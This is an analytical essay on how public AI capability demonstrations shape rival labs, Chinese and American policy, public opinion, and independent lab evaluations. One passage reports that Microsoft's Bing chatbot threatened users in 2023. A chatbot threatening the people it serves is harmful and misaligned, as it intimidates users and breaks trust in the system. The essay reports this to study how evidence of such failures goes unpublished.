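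A demonstration can therefore bring forward a rival's release within days or weeks, but changing what the rival can build takes longer. Navier–Stokes is only a partial exception, because OpenAI went from a rumour to a proof in four days when it already had the model and the computing power and only had to decide how to use them. As AI systems take over more research, companies may be able to respond this quickly to more kinds of news.

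The response to Mythos Preview is the hardest to interpret. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity. But the programme had begun on 5 February, so OpenAI may have planned the expansion before it heard about Mythos. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

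Even if OpenAI was reacting, it may not have been racing dangerously. Giving defenders better tools is different from rushing a stronger model into training, although both would look like a rapid response to a competitor. Ding suggests comparing a company's actions with the compute and deployment schedules it had before the warning. Moving a training run from June to April would be good evidence of pursuit, but starting one in April as planned would not. Companies rarely publish these schedules, but an outside evaluator with access to internal records could check them without revealing the dates to rivals.

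## How governments and the public respond

In July 2017, less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch led the United States to create NASA. If they are right, the effect of DeepMind's matches on Chinese policy was more important than their results in Go.

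### Did AlphaGo change Chinese policy?

Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese technology companies and once ran Google's business in China, made the best-known case for this in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in March 2016, and that the country caught "an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. He also points to how soon the plan followed Ke's defeat, and says that Chinese investors provided 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017.

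The viewing figure is uncertain because DeepMind claimed only that more than 200 million people had watched in total. The funding figure is weak evidence of a nationwide rush. According to estimates in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Chinese AI startups raised nearly $5 billion from 19 investments in 2017, while American startups raised $4.4 billion from 155. The average Chinese investment was about nine times as large, so one or two deals could have decided which country raised more.

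Better evidence comes from two unnamed professors who advised the government on AI. They told the New York Times in July 2017 that the Go defeats had influenced the plan and, "as a sort of Sputnik moment", had opened the way to new funding. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* and AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* both repeated this account. Jeffrey Ding (2018) also relies on it in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, where he writes that the matches made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. These three publications therefore count as one piece of evidence, from two people who had reason to welcome more money for their field.

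The plan's history begins before AlphaGo became famous. Most of the dates below come from Wu (2019), *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*, a set of slides by a computer scientist at Zhejiang University. The dates for the list of major science projects come from Jeffrey Ding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Three senior Chinese engineers discuss "AI 2.0" |
| 21 December 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering approves a study of a national AI strategy |
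| January 2016 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The study begins, and its members decide to propose a national research programme |
| Mid-May 2016 | They submit the proposal |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 major science projects, without one for AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
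| July 2017 | The government publishes the national plan |

AlphaGo can't have started this process, because the academy approved the study a month before DeepMind announced the program. Ke's defeat can't explain much either. AI had been on the list of major projects since February, and by Wu's account the plan also had to pass a committee on science reform, the cabinet and the Standing Committee of the Politburo. Officials are unlikely to have drafted it and taken it through all three in under two months.

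The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible influence. One week after the last game, a group that was supposed to write a study decided to propose a national programme instead. According to Wu's slides, the group did so because officials wanted AI research to produce useful applications along the way. But those officials had almost certainly heard about the match, and it may have made them more receptive. The July list is evidence against an immediate change of strategy, unless the government had nearly finished the list when the proposal arrived.

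### Other causes of the plan

The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, shortly before China added AI to its list. In the Boston Global Forum article, the defence analyst Elsa Kania says these reports got more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, and several of their ideas reappeared in Chinese plans. This explanation fits well with the plan's text, translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, which calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and refers to the strategies of other developed countries.

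China also had its own reasons. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* argues that the government mainly wanted to deal with problems at home, such as transport in its largest cities and the rising cost of health care for an ageing population. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Yunhe Pan (2016) likewise based his recommendations on the country's social needs and on changes in how people produce and share information. Pan led the academy's study, so his reasons are better evidence about the proposal than an investor's recollections.

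Ordinary people noticed the match. Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling, in *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, compared Google searches across countries and found that interest in AI jumped at the time of the Lee Sedol match where "AlphaGo" was a common search, but not elsewhere. Part of this pattern is to be expected, since people who look up AlphaGo are likely to look up AI as well. The comparison also leaves out China, where few people use Google. On Baidu, China's main search engine, Jeffrey Ding found that searches for "artificial intelligence" rose similarly after the match and after the American reports, though neither increase shows what officials thought.

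The clearest effect was on the Chinese army, which usually learns from other countries' wars. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, writes that the army's thinking about AI was "influenced not by a war but by a game". It held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and its strategists concluded that AI could play an important part in command decisions. That was a large leap, because a commander has to act on incomplete and often false information, while both players in a game of Go see the whole board and obey the same rules.

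China's government doesn't seem to have used the 2017 match to rally the public, since it banned websites from showing Ke's games live. Kania suggests the ban may have had more to do with Google, which left the Chinese market in 2010 after disputes over censorship and hacking.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Kai-Fu Lee's. China would probably have adopted a national AI plan within a few years even without AlphaGo, because work on one had begun and the government had other reasons to want it. The match against Lee Sedol probably made AI a higher priority and may have brought the plan forward. Comparing drafts of the academy's proposal from before and after the March 2016 match would show how much the proposal changed.

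### The warning to American banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 10 April news had come out that the US Federal Reserve and Treasury had called in the heads of the country's largest banks. Officials warned them that the model could pose an unprecedented threat to their computer systems, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Banks were already worried that an attack could stop them from sending money, and Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that this helped bring the issue to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's attention.

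The Fed had not used the model when it gave this warning, and it had no access for at least three months afterward. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and therefore who could check its claims about the model. JPMorganChase, one of Anthropic's first partners, was able to test Mythos for a time while its regulator could not.

The officials were probably right to act anyway. A needless meeting wastes a few hours, while ignoring an accurate warning could have left the payment system open to attack. But because officials had good reason to meet even if they doubted the warning, the meeting was poor evidence that it was accurate. People who treated the meeting as independent confirmation were mostly counting Anthropic's announcement twice. Suppose officials would have met in 90% of cases if Anthropic's claims were true and in 80% if the company was exaggerating. Someone who had thought the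 two equally likely should then raise the chance that the claims were true from 50% to only 53%.

The British AI Security Institute's tests were much better evidence, because its staff used the model and reported where it failed as well as where it succeeded. The institute would probably have run those tests without the publicity, since it exists to examine new models and had tested the hacking skills of earlier ones. Without the publicity, the meeting with the banks almost certainly wouldn't have happened that week, but a similar one would probably have followed later in 2026, since Epoch AI estimates that Mythos was only about seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's announcement therefore seems mainly to have made American financial officials act sooner.

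### Why the cryptography results caused less alarm

Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026. Three days later NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed them and remained confident in its standards.

NIST's task was easier than the Fed's. Anthropic had published the attack along with proofs that a computer could check, so nobody needed access to the unreleased model. NIST also had a narrower question to answer, which was whether the attack breaks two particular standards. It employs cryptographers who can answer that, whereas a central bank has little reason to employ people who can measure how well an AI model attacks a network.

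NIST's decision to change nothing is informative because it could have decided otherwise. If the attack had broken the standards, NIST would have had good reason to say so quickly, because organisations around the world were already moving their systems to those standards. Its advice to continue that move is much weaker evidence of a reaction, since it had been giving that advice for years. NIST's confidence in the standards also applies only to the attack as published, and outside cryptographers expect the attack to improve.

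The Fed might have become less worried about Mythos, or more worried, if it had been able to test something similarly narrow, such as whether the model could break into a copy of a typical bank's network. Anthropic could have allowed that test without publishing any unpatched flaws.

### What demonstrations do to public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how news headlines affect people's concerns about AI. Some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present problems, which still concerned them more. People may respond differently to a capability demonstration,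 such as a video of a model breaking into a computer, and a single exposure doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Polls cover longer periods but can't isolate a cause. The Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, and a similar number the following summer, how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%, too large a change to be due to chance with samples of that size. ChatGPT's release doesn't clearly explain the rise, because OpenAI had released it two weeks before the first poll, when the share was still almost the same as in 2021. Between the two polls, millions of people tried chatbots, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known researchers signed public warnings about AI, any of which could have contributed.

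Concern then stopped rising. Pew put it at 50% in June 2025, although AI systems had improved greatly over the previous two years and developers had demonstrated this many times. Most people probably paid little attention to benchmark records or had already made up their minds.

Expert forecasts moved further. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, though the second survey also covered more conferences. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the question was about machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116. A 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that few respondents had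 a firm view.

The evidence from forecasts around individual releases is weaker. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier around only 17 of the 30 releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study. A fair coin gives at least 17 heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time. The forecasters may still have responded to the releases. Like investors, they already expected progress, so a good model that was slightly worse than they expected could move the date later.

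### When developers choose the evidence

Legislators usually want evidence before they restrict a new technology, and much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from the companies they would be restricting. Suppose a developer runs 50 safety tests, its model fails 15 of them, and the developer publishes only 30 of the passes. Every published result is true, but a regulator who takes them for a fair sample will conclude that the failure rate is very unlikely to exceed 10%, when it is actually 30%.

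In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that calls for more evidence can make good evidence harder to get. In their main example, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The company had little to gain from one, even though other developers could have learned from it.

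Casper and colleagues add that some harms are harder to measure than others. Subtle bias in how a model describes a group of people, for example, is much harder to detect than insults, which are easy to count. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence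 at low cost.

Casper and colleagues disagree with their opponents less than it seems. The 17 researchers they criticise had said in an article that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, and a duty to register a model commits a government to very little. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

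Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and registration of advanced models whether or not the developer plans to release them. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each, though that count is now out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill partly because he wanted policy to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed a less strict law, made up mostly of process rules, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

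The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the costs are practically negligible. A form takes little time to fill in, but a government would have to protect a register of unreleased models well, because it would be very valuable to rivals and foreign spies. Developers can also report selectively, for example by describing mild risks at length, unless somebody can check their reports against internal records. Casper and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.

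They worry mostly about developers that hide danger, but a developer can also exaggerate it, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with Mythos. Registration would help in both cases. If Anthropic had been required to register Mythos and let a government laboratory test it before the announcement, the Fed could have called the banks with an independent test result. Legislators should also accept a successful demonstration as proof that a capability exists, which answers the objection that a risk is purely speculative, but they should infer very little from the lack of one, because developers rarely have a reason to demonstrate something that would get their product banned.

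### Showing strength without provoking an attack

A government that convincingly displays its AI capabilities may deter an enemy, but it may also persuade the enemy to strike before the gap grows. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this strategy restraint. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is. The overwhelming advantage that could provoke one may turn out to be impossible, but adversaries might still fear it.

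A state can't prove its good intentions here by spending money. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained state and 15 to an aggressive one, which could gain the extra 5 by later dominating its rivals. The restrained state would pay up to 10 to signal its good intentions, and the aggressive state would pay the same to imitate it. In Spence's example, a diploma distinguishes capable applicants because they can earn it more easily. Here the aggressive state has more to gain from the signal, so the restrained state can't distinguish itself by spending more.

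A penalty for breaking a promise works better, as long as it is larger than the gain from breaking it, which is 5 in the example. Damage to a country's reputation might not be enough, especially if the country had become too powerful to care. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the country place something valuable out of its own reach. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that it would lose them if it attacked.

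Powerful AI could undermine even this arrangement. If it raised the gain from domination from 5 to 50, chips worth 6 would no longer deter anyone. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a promise that is sincere today may not last, because new leaders may not be bound by it and the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

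Adversaries are easier to reassure if they are unsure what they face. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give a country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 20% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Together, these give a 5% chance of destruction. If the rival would attack at 4% but not below, halving the 20% figure would be enough to prevent an attack, because it would reduce the chance of destruction to 2.5%. The United States could do this without proving that it is harmless, and even imperfect measures, such as new limits on the president's power to start a war, might be enough.

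Some of these measures would also reveal a country's strength. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but a sudden change to the oversight rules might lead other countries to infer that such weapons were close. They think the benefit would probably outweigh this risk, because a change in procedure is only weak evidence of a breakthrough. That reasoning seems less convincing if a dozen changes are made at once.

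Companies make the problem worse without intending to. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory and the American government had no part in its matches. A company that announces a record to impress customers may therefore also send a military signal that no government approved.

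Announcements about unreleased models make it especially hard for an adversary to believe in American restraint. The adversary would have to be confident that the systems it knows about are safe and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. A company that publishes a striking result from a model nobody outside the company has seen shows that such systems exist. The company could reduce the alarm by telling foreign governments what else the model can and can't do, but they would have little reason to believe it without testing the model themselves.

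## Whether demonstrations overstate or understate capability

A foreign government that hears about a striking AI result has to guess whether the developer's systems are weaker or stronger than they look, and the same demonstration can both overstate and understate capability. The o3 preview that OpenAI showed in December 2024 made the version released later look much better at ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than it was. But the preview's huge cost also made that level of performance look further out of reach than it was. A later OpenAI model matched it cheaply within about a year.

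### Four comparisons

People who disagree about whether demonstrations exaggerate are often comparing them with different things:

- **Ordinary use:** what a typical customer gets, with normal settings and no expert help.
- **The same model's best:** what it can do with the best prompts, tools and computing power anyone has found.
- **The developer's strongest unreleased model.**
- **Models a year later.**

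An honest demonstration can't overstate the model's best performance by much, because the model did the task, though luck or unreported human help may have contributed. The developer's strongest unreleased model is usually at least as capable. For both comparisons, the main question is therefore how much the demonstration understates capability. The model usually performs worse in ordinary use than in the demonstration, because the developer chooses the task, the settings and often which attempt to show.

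Audiences also draw conclusions from a demonstration about tasks it did not include, and those conclusions can overestimate every version of the system. Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory, for example, led people to expect far too much of it in cancer treatment.

### Getting it right every time

One impressive answer is weak evidence of how often a model will give another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times, and the researchers used those answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

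| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were less than 7 points apart on the first measure and 29 points apart on the second.

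GPT-6.2 Astra is still more consistent than its single-try score suggests. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because it nearly always fails on the same few questions. A business can find these failures by testing in advance, but if a model fails unpredictably, someone has to check every answer. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

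These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong at least once. The figures also don't show that models are less reliable than people, because the researchers didn't measure how consistently people answer. Human testers with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models did on a single try. Even that score slightly overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of four testers solved.

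### Field trials

A model's good score on a coding test is also weak evidence of how much time it will save a programmer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Dubach (2026) points out that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

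METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time AI reduced the original developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Leaving out such tasks can greatly reduce the measured benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the rest. AI would save 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those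 four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 of 70 hours, or 7%.

A reanalysis gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

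Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. The developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI helped them, so these estimates need a large downward adjustment. The true effect in early 2026 was probably somewhere in the wide range between the trial and survey results, and coding agents have improved since.

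### Why one performance misleads

Success at a hard task is good evidence that a person can do an easier one, but it may be weaker evidence for an AI system. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tended to struggle with opposite kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' worst categories. The researchers had chosen all the questions to make models fail, so the correlation may be weaker for ordinary questions.

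Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied people's inferences directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people who have seen an answer to one question predict whether another will be answered correctly. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' strengths and weaknesses didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had led them to trust it on too many others.

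A model that helps people with many work tasks can still make them worse at others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at a range of tasks. On one task that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

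Failures can also mislead people. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared posts about silly mistakes users had found in newly launched models. A user may ask dozens of questions and post the one absurd answer, much as a developer may make dozens of attempts and show the one success. Deciding that a model can't do mathematics because it miscounted coffee mugs is as bad a generalisation as trusting it to count because it proved a theorem.

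### What more effort can get from a model

Many models do much better when they spend longer reasoning. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. Gemini 4 Neon didn't improve. The gain also depends on the kind of task. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and algorithmic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. An audience therefore can't apply a standard correction to a published score.

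Better software and methods can matter as much as longer reasoning, as memory settings did on ARC-AGI-3 and repeated self-checking did on olympiad problems. Developers usually know how to get good results from their own models at launch, so an outsider's hasty test may understate a model's capability more than the developer's demonstration does.

### Unreleased models

Outsiders can seldom compare a developer's public models with those it withholds, but figures Anthropic published in spring 2026 allow a rough estimate of the gap. The company combines many benchmarks into a score called AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index. Its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld, scored 5.8 points above that trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a public model from about the same time, scored 1.0 point above it. The 4.8-point difference equals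 about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The gap was probably wider for some skills, particularly building exploits.

People who watch only public models may also misjudge how fast AI is improving. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models that reason before answering. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Including the company's newer internal models makes that harder to believe and raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9.

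Anthropic's own account was more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and considered that more likely too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

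A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement may have been accurate. But many readers would have pictured something closer to 1.5, and they didn't learn that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. This mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed from current models.

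METR's evidence that the August report understated the acceleration is decent but not conclusive. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but its summary didn't mention that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

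Staff at Anthropic reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, explains how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training, so if only the methods speed up, they might have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, because a ninefold increase in labour alone only triples the results. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. The agreement with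 the polls is weak evidence, because the calculation rests on rough assumptions and people are poor judges of their own speed.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had made a similar calculation from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This inference assumes that each line was as useful as before and that the code was no wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

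### Limits that soon fell

Evidence that AI can't do something can go out of date even faster than evidence that it can. The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

However, ARC-AGI-3 may not be typical, because people remember the limits that models have overcome better than those that remain. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. Developers also seem more likely to overcome a limit quickly when they can score their progress automatically, as they can in a game.

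Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research are getting harder to measure. Saturated benchmarks are probably one reason.

### Ten demonstrations in hindsight

The table covers ten prominent demonstrations from between 2011 and April 2026 that have enough later evidence to judge. They include matches, videos, benchmark scores, a contest and withheld models, but are not a random sample.

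| Demonstration | What it implied | What later evidence showed | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | It could soon help doctors choose treatments | A leading cancer hospital shelved its version without using it on patients | Overstated |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | It was better at Go than the best humans | It also beat Ke Jie, though similar programs later lost to strange strategies | About right for normal play |
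| AlphaStar wins ten private games, 2018 | It was better than top professionals | Under stricter rules, it ranked above 99.8% of players but below some | Overstated |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | Releasing it would be dangerous | The feared harms hadn't appeared nine months later | Probably overstated |
| Google's Gemini video, 2023 | Gemini could discuss live video | It had needed still images and typed hints, but a live version followed after 16 months | Overstated the product, not later ones |
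| Devin does a freelance job, 2024 | It could do paid programming work | It succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks in one test, but coding agents then improved greatly | Overstated the product, not later ones |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | Such scores were possible but very expensive | The released model scored far lower, but a later one matched the preview cheaply | Overstated the product, understated later ones |
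| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Voters rated Meta's new model second best | The released version ranked 32nd | Overstated |
| Gold-medal olympiad scores, 2025 | General-purpose models could solve hard contest problems | Google's released version reached only bronze, but within a year or so models solved famous open problems | Overstated one product, understated later models |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, 2026 | It was far better at finding and exploiting flaws | Outside tests supported the claim about exploiting flaws more than the one about finding them | About right for exploiting, possibly overstated for finding |

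In eight of the ten rows, the demonstration made the system of the time, or the product based on it, look better or more dangerous than it was. None clearly understated the system it showed. But four rows from the Gemini video to the olympiad, apart from Llama 4, mention later models, and within about two years those models matched or exceeded what the demonstration had implied.

The eight-in-ten figure isn't a good estimate of how often developers exaggerate, because disputed demonstrations attract more later testing. Suppose a company shows eight demonstrations, of which six are accurate and two are exaggerated. If people remember both exaggerated demonstrations but only one accurate one, two-thirds of those they remember are exaggerated, compared with a quarter of those the company showed.

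Neither fraction includes the 12 private failures. Each would have shown something the company's systems couldn't do, so leaving them out of a table of public demonstrations makes those systems look more capable. Such a table also leaves out private successes, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI's 2026 mathematics release is more informative than most demonstrations because outsiders know roughly how many problems the model tried.

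### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anyone can compare a demonstration with the public model's performance in ordinary use, and with next year's models once they are released, but comparing it with the company's unreleased models or failed attempts requires access to the laboratory. Evaluators have done this work under very different terms of access.

| Work | What evaluators could see | What the company controlled |
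|---|---|---|
| METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for ten business days, and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| METR's review on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
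| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Access like an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Four organisations inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever each agreement covers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The first row comes from METR (2026) and the second from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic described its new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

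A company's veto over a review is worse for readers than a right to redact it, because a veto can hide that the review exists. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see one critical review out of seven (14%) instead of four out of ten (40%). Readers of a heavily redacted review at least know that something is missing if the evaluator is allowed to say so, as METR was in its November assessment.

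The redactions in that assessment were still a serious loss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since releasing such information could intensify a race, but outsiders can't check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR guessed, for example, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of it to AI.

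METR's access also had limits. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, didn't ask to try the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. An evaluator who relies on a company's records may miss whatever the company didn't record. Using a model for a few days would reveal less about long-term trends but more about how it behaves outside benchmarks.

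Evaluators may hesitate to criticise a company that can withdraw their access. METR's record is reassuring. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and in May METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. With most of its tests too easy for the latest models, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

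Delays may become a bigger problem than redactions. METR's judgement about the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate in that time. The work itself took that long, and OpenAI's right to request postponements could cause further delays. A fixed limit, like ARC Prize's 30 days, would help.

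Of OpenAI's four evaluators, METR measures capability, while Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, Goodfire studies how models work internally, and Transluce builds tools for examining model behaviour. Findings from the last three may matter more for safety than another benchmark score would, even if they don't show how a public demonstration compares with OpenAI's best internal model.

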